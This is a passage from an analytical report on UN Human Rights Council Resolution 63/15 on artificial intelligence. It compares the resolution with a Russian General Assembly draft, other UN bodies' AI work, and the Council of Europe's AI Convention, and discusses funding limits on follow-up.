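The best defence of the mild wording is that the sponsors needed consensus. This is an inference from the Council's record, as Bangladesh did not give this reason when it announced the draft. China and India had disassociated themselves from 53/29, which asked governments for very little. Independent verification would have demanded much more, because companies would have to open their systems to outsiders, and 17 days was a short time to negotiate it.

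The same defence is much weaker for unlawful systems. In July 2026 the Council adopted without a vote the resolution on disinformation, which included the call to "refrain from or cease" using them. Members' terms run by calendar year, so the same 47 states were still serving in October. It is hard to see why they would have refused a sentence they had accepted three months earlier.

A better argument for the sponsors is that the earlier calls still stand, and Shany lists past Council resolutions among the preamble's sources. But someone negotiating over AI in 2027 will probably read Resolution 63/15 first.

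Velez, writing for the International Commission of Jurists, was more positive. He called the Council's work on new technologies at this session a "salutary contribution" to human rights and singled out 63/15 as particularly noteworthy. The Commission liked the resolution's insistence that a few actors should not hold all the technical capacity. That concern makes sense for an organisation of lawyers, whose clients may need someone other than the supplier to examine a system.

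One could object that the UN has made similar appeals for years with little result. In 78/265 the Assembly "resolves" to bridge AI divides and calls for money and technology for developing countries, which is firmer than anything in a preamble. The sponsors could reply that the Human Rights Council has no money to distribute, but can treat unequal capacity as a human rights problem, giving a government that negotiates with a large supplier more than a commercial reason to demand access to test results. That reply is also an inference, though a fairly convincing one.

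In a statement published by ISHR, civil society groups expressed both praise and regrets about the resolution. They welcomed its recognition that AI affects economic, social and cultural rights. This recognition is not entirely new, because the Council had already written in resolution 53/29 that AI used without appropriate safeguards can pose serious risks to those rights. Resolution 63/15 is more concrete about what is at stake, such as labour standards and the environment.

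They wanted the core group to look more closely at environmental harm in future. The first mention arguably had to be short, because a detailed paragraph on water or electricity use would have started an argument about what the right to a healthy environment requires. But that reason would not justify a second resolution that also mentioned environmental harm only once.

The groups also thought that the Council could have used stronger language on how AI increases the dangers for historically marginalised people. Some of what they wanted exists in other resolutions. Resolution 53/29 names racial and religious minorities, Indigenous Peoples and people in rural areas, among others. The UN Human Rights Council (2026) expressed concern in its July resolution on disinformation that people use synthetic media and intimate images to drive women and girls out of public life. The preamble of 63/15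 mentions children and victims of racism, but this does not answer the groups' complaint, which is mostly about how strong the language is.

They most regretted that the resolution did not deal sufficiently with AI's effects on freedom of assembly and association, or with the harm from AI-enabled surveillance, which they regard as a present threat. Some campaigners had been more satisfied in 2023. ECNL, a legal group that had contributed to the text of Resolution 53/29, responded favourably in *UN HRC resolutions offer crucial safeguards for civil society* (2023). Even in Resolution 53/29, the Human Rights Council named assembly and association only as rights at risk from digital technology in general. Its list of rights at particular risk from AI includes privacy, expression and a fair hearing, but not assembly or association.

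The sponsors partly answered this objection in August, when Bangladesh promised not to duplicate existing processes. The promise was about procedures, but the same reasoning could apply to wording, because the Human Rights Council has dealt with surveillance elsewhere. In its 2023 privacy resolution, the Council expressed serious concern about the proportionality of remote biometric surveillance.

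In April 2025 the Council went further in a resolution on human rights defenders, which Norway led and more than 50 countries backed. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *UN resolution to protect human-rights defenders* (2025), it called on governments to ensure that nobody uses facial recognition or other biometric tools for mass surveillance. The July 2026 resolution on free expression also condemns unlawful surveillance, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution*.

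The 2025 resolution's sentence on mass surveillance also makes the omission harder to defend. The Council adopted that resolution by consensus, so the sponsors could have copied the sentence with little risk. Instead, people have to find protection in resolutions on other subjects. For example, the police might use facial recognition to identify a student after a peaceful march. The 2025 resolution covers human rights defenders, and the police may say that she isn't one. She can still rely on the right of peaceful assembly in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and on the Council's 2021 privacy resolution, which mentions the surveillance of peaceful protesters.

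## October to December 2026: how the resolution fits with other UN work on AI

Seven weeks after the Council adopted Resolution 63/15, the General Assembly's Second Committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The committee deals with economic and financial matters and includes all 193 member states. The vote was much closer than the one in February, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2.

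Accounts of the vote differ on its date and the number of abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relays the UN's press release, gives 25 November and 47 abstentions. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives 42 abstentions. Sputnik published its story at 04:49 GMT on 25 November, which was still 24 November in New York, so the vote took place no later than the 24th. The UN's abstention figure is more reliable because it brings the total to 183 states, the same number that took part in the committee's vote on sand and dust storms. Sputnik's figure brings the total to 178.

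A committee only recommends a text to the full Assembly, which was due to consider this one in December. No vote had been reported by 5 December. If states vote in the Assembly as they did in committee, the resolution will pass, because abstentions are not counted in working out the majority.

### What the Russian draft says

According to EconoTimes, the draft confirms the UN as a place for governments to discuss how civilian AI can serve development, and addresses support for the Panel and the Dialogue. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, presented it as a way for governments to review the two bodies' first year, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (*UN General Assembly Committee Approves Russian Draft Resolution on AI*, 2026, title translated from Russian).

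According to RAPSI, the text gives the UN the central role in coordinating the global discussion of AI. It also stresses technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity, narrowing digital divides, and "digital sovereignty", which usually means a state's control over the data, networks and technology its people depend on. *Russian Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Approved in the Second Committee* (2026, title also translated), from the Russian online newspaper Vek, adds that the draft warns against a few companies and states monopolising AI.

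None of these reports mentions human rights in the draft, but they are short, so this is weak evidence about what the text contains. Digital sovereignty can help or harm rights, depending on who invokes it. A health ministry might use the idea to keep patient records inside the country, while an interior ministry might use it to reject outside criticism of its Internet monitoring.

Russia changed the draft during the negotiations. Chumakov said it removed the most disputed passages after other states accused it of setting up parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the summary of the first Dialogue, and paying too much attention to open-source technology. The complaint about selective quotation is serious because the Dialogue's two co-chairs wrote the summary on their own authority. If the Assembly quoted the parts that one sponsor liked, those parts would gain a standing that states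 had never agreed to give them.

### The arguments for and against

Chumakov said the draft's supporters did not want "a handful of states and corporations" to decide how they develop digital technology. He said Western governments used pretexts to delay decisions on sharing technology and helping poorer countries. Cuba argued that developing countries need a meaningful part in creating AI, using it and writing its rules.

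The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. It was probably referring to open-source AI, given what Chumakov said about the negotiations.

Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. EconoTimes does not name the process, but the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact fits the description. States had bargained hard over how to prepare for that review. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* explains that an earlier draft of Resolution 79/325 would have had the diplomats in charge of the review lead governments in negotiating a declaration on priorities for AI governance. In the final version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue hold consultations on "common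 understandings" instead. A resolution that sets out priorities six months before that Dialogue preempts the compromise.

Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United Kingdom said the vote proved the text lacked consensus. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland voted against the text too.

Two other statements are harder to fit into a dispute between Russia and the West. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for developing countries, including the least developed, to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. When the Assembly appointed the Panel, Guterres said that it would let every state engage "on an equal footing", whatever its technological capacity, according to Broadband Breakfast's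 *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*. Zambia's objection was in effect that developing countries need money to do this. A government has to fly people to New York, and before that it needs someone at home with the time and training to read the Panel's report.

Chumakov's explanation of the vote looks too simple, since at least one of the countries he wanted to help did not support him. But the Western statements don't disprove it, because countries can object to procedure when a text's aims are awkward to attack in public.

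### Why this draft split states and Resolution 63/15 did not

None of the reported statements compares the two texts, so any explanation is an inference.

The ideas in the draft cannot be the whole reason. Resolution 63/15 also expresses concern about concentration in AI and supports technology transfer and access to open models. Two EU members, Austria and Greece, helped draft it. The European Union can evidently accept these ideas, at least in the preamble of a human rights resolution.

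The choice of forum matters more, because the United States is not a member of the Council and so could not ask for a vote in Geneva. It can ask for one in New York, where votes have become routine. The Second Committee approved the AI draft in a batch of 13 texts, 12 of them by recorded vote. The batch also included a text on sand and dust storms, which the United States opposed because it referred to meetings in Tehran. According to the UN voting record, a resolution on digital technology passed by 174 votes to 2 in the committee's 2025 session, with Argentina and the United States against. An American vote against the Russian draft therefore needs little explanation, but the other 56 votes against it do need explaining.

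The best explanation for those is probably that Russia's draft dealt with institutions. In Resolution 63/15 the Council cited the Panel and mentioned the Dialogue but did not try to direct either. The Russian draft would have the Assembly comment on their first year and their purpose before the consultations on priorities. This explanation fits what the European Union and Canada said, and even Mexico's statement in support. Russia, like Bangladesh in August, said that its text created no duplicate processes, but Bangladesh's claim was easier to believe because its resolution left the existing bodies alone.

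The draft may also have lost votes because Russia sponsored it. Many of the states that spoke against it support Ukraine, though reportedly none of them gave the war as a reason. China's 2024 resolution on capacity-building dealt with many of the same issues and passed without a vote, with American support. This suggests that the sponsor matters but does not prove it, because the American government has since changed and in 2024 there was no Panel or Dialogue to argue about.

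### Who does what

The UN's work on AI is now roughly divided as follows.

| Body or process | Main task | What it can produce | Connection with the Council's work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human Rights Council and OHCHR | What human rights law requires | Resolutions, expert mandates, reports | — |
| Scientific Panel | Evidence on AI's effects | Annual reports that may not prescribe policy | Resolution 63/15 cites its first report |
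| Global Dialogue | Exchange between governments and others | Summaries; "common understandings" in 2027 | OHCHR helped prepare the session on human rights |
| UNESCO | Ethics | Its 2021 Recommendation and advice to governments | Resolution 63/15 refers to its recommendations |
| Assembly's First Committee | Military AI | Resolutions and talks between states | Resolution 63/15 refers to the law of armed conflict |

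The strongest formal links are between the bodies that the Assembly created. The Panel has to present its reports at the Dialogue, and the second Dialogue feeds into the review of the Compact. Guterres called the Panel "a crucial bridge between cutting-edge AI research and policymaking" in a UN statement of August 2025, but it has no duty to report to the Council. The Council's entries in the last column are mostly citations, which nobody has to act on. If the Panel found next year that a type of policing software misidentifies thousands of people, the finding would go to the Dialogue automatically, but it would reach the Council only if a delegation, an expert or OHCHR brought it there.

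Human rights also have an uncertain place in the Dialogue. Three legal scholars reviewed delegations' July statements in *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither did Japan, Türkiye or a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building. The scholars concluded that a human rights approach to AI "divides jurisdictions" and thought the Dialogue could more easily produce commitments on universal access to the technology.

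The conclusion is plausible for the Dialogue but too broad for governments in general. Bangladesh, which led Resolution 63/15, belongs to the Group of 77, as do five of its seven partners in the core group. A bloc's joint statement contains only what all its members can agree on for that meeting, and they may say much more elsewhere. Japan's silence also doesn't seem to reflect hostility to human rights. Judging by the July statements, many governments seem to see the Dialogue as a place to discuss access and development, and Geneva as the place to discuss rights.

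That division lets governments specialise, and a dispute over technology transfer does not have to hold up a text on privacy. EJIL: Talk! makes a similar case for the Dialogue's relations with smaller forums such as the G7 and the OECD, arguing that governments can compare these forums' different approaches at the Dialogue without replacing them. The drawback is that a technology ministry may attend the Dialogue every year without ever reading a Council resolution.

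Some mandates overlap. One of the Dialogue's four themes in July was human rights and oversight, which is also the Council's subject. UNESCO recommends ethical impact assessments and OHCHR recommends human rights impact assessments, both of which require officials to ask who could be harmed and to consult the people affected. An immigration ministry that wants software to decide which asylum seekers get an early interview could use both methods, and would be sensible to merge them into one procedure.

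Overlap does more harm when the UN's standards differ. UNESCO's members agreed in 2021 that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. A government that runs such a system will prefer to quote Resolution 63/15, whose opening paragraphs call for "appropriate measures". In Resolution 59/11, the Council requested regular meetings of UN bodies. These could help if OHCHR used them to compare the standards line by line and publish the differences.

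Governments complain about duplication selectively. The European Union objected to Russia's draft partly because it pre-empted another process, but two EU members helped start a second series of resolutions on AI in the Council. Russia wants the UN to coordinate discussion of civilian AI, but it voted against the Assembly's 2025 resolution on military AI. So did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

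The American vote was a reversal, as the United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024. A year later it said that the new one risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The text proposed much less. According to the machine-made record in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), it provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The military talks are therefore in the same city as the Council, which makes it easier for the same diplomats to follow both. The shared location does not oblige those working on weapons to adopt OHCHR's advice that armies give up systems whose risks they cannot reduce.

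### The Council of Europe's treaty

None of the UN processes has produced a binding agreement on AI, but the Council of Europe has. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the UN and the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can join, and the United States signed on the first day.

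Five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, must ratify the Convention before it enters into force, and it will bind only those that have ratified it. The Council of Europe's Treaty Office publishes the current list of ratifications, which is the first thing to check before relying on the Convention in any country.

Where a state is bound by the Convention, the treaty is more useful than Resolution 63/15, which sets out only what states "should" do. Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. Article 14 requires that people affected by a system with significant effects on their rights can get enough information to contest decisions and can complain to a competent authority. A welfare claimant whom software has wrongly flagged for fraud could hold her government to these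 as treaty obligations, though national law would determine how directly she could use them in court.

On prohibitions, though, the Convention demands less than the Assembly did in 2024. It requires states to assess whether they need a moratorium or a ban on uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, but a government can do the assessment and decide against a ban. The Assembly called for states to "refrain from or cease" using unlawful systems, but that call isn't binding, and states seem more willing to accept strong wording when it doesn't bind them.

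The Convention also has gaps that the UN texts do not. It applies to public authorities and companies acting for them, but each state may choose how to deal with the risks from other private companies. It excludes national defence and lets states leave out activities that protect national security, if those activities are consistent with international law. The accounts of Resolution 63/15's text mention no such exclusions, and the resolution is addressed to every UN member, including those that will never join a Council of Europe treaty. A lawyer in a country that has ratified the Convention would start with it and use the UN resolutions for subjects it leaves out, such as national defence.

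### Who can afford the follow-up

Bangladesh and its partners kept Resolution 63/15 modest, with no new expert post, so its follow-up depends on bodies that are already short of money. The High Commissioner's June 2025 letter about work his office (OHCHR) could not carry out was an early sign of how serious the shortage had become. According to UN Geneva, the Council responded by asking OHCHR for updated assessments that August and December of any other activities at risk in 2025 and 2026.

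At the same session, at least 12 of the Council's 25 resolutions asked OHCHR or the High Commissioner for a report or study, on subjects including women's sport, arms transfers and the effects of lenders' conditions on poor countries. Most of these requests are reasonable individually, but an office in financial trouble cannot be expected to do them all well.

The Council's President at the time, Jürg Lauber of Switzerland, said that states had made informed decisions because they saw cost figures before adopting the resolutions. He also encouraged delegations in Geneva to press their colleagues in New York for the full budget. This was good advice, because different diplomats order the reports and negotiate the money. A government can therefore sponsor a study in Geneva and support budget cuts in New York with few people noticing.

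The shortage has not stopped OHCHR's work on AI. In June 2026 it published, on schedule, the study of states' duties that the Council had requested in that same July 2025 session. Under Resolution 59/11, OHCHR must next hold a meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society before the Council's 64th session in early 2027, and submit a summary to that session. The meeting would be an obvious occasion to ask what governments have done about Resolution 63/15. If OHCHR postpones it, as it had to do with the Advisory Committee's session in August 2026, the two groups of states sponsoring AI resolutions will lose their best chance to coordinate before they draft again.

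Cuts at OHCHR also affect the newer bodies. Its staff helped write the Scientific Panel's first report and prepare the human rights session of the Dialogue. With fewer staff to lend, the office would have less influence in the two places where someone most needs to raise human rights.

The independent experts are another possible source of follow-up, though cost-saving measures have reduced their work too. The civil society groups whose statement ISHR published want states to judge any further changes case by case and to preserve the experts' contact with the General Assembly. That contact has mattered for AI because David Kaye's 2018 report, which raised many of the questions the UN is still discussing, went to the Assembly. If an expert on housing or health can write only one report a year instead of two, she may well put off writing about AI.

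States could also raise AI in the Council's periodic review of each country's human rights record, without a new post or study. The Gambia, Luxembourg and South Korea suggested this in 2024. A delegation could ask a government which AI systems its police use, whether anyone independent has tested them, and how a person can contest a result. The answers would be on record for the next review.

However, the review works only if governments take part. The same civil society statement names Nicaragua and the United States for persistently failing to cooperate with the review, and calls for a dedicated debate in the Council. The current cycle of reviews ends in 2027. Other states can still use the review to question governments that buy AI, but for now they cannot use it to question the United States, where many of the largest companies selling AI are based.
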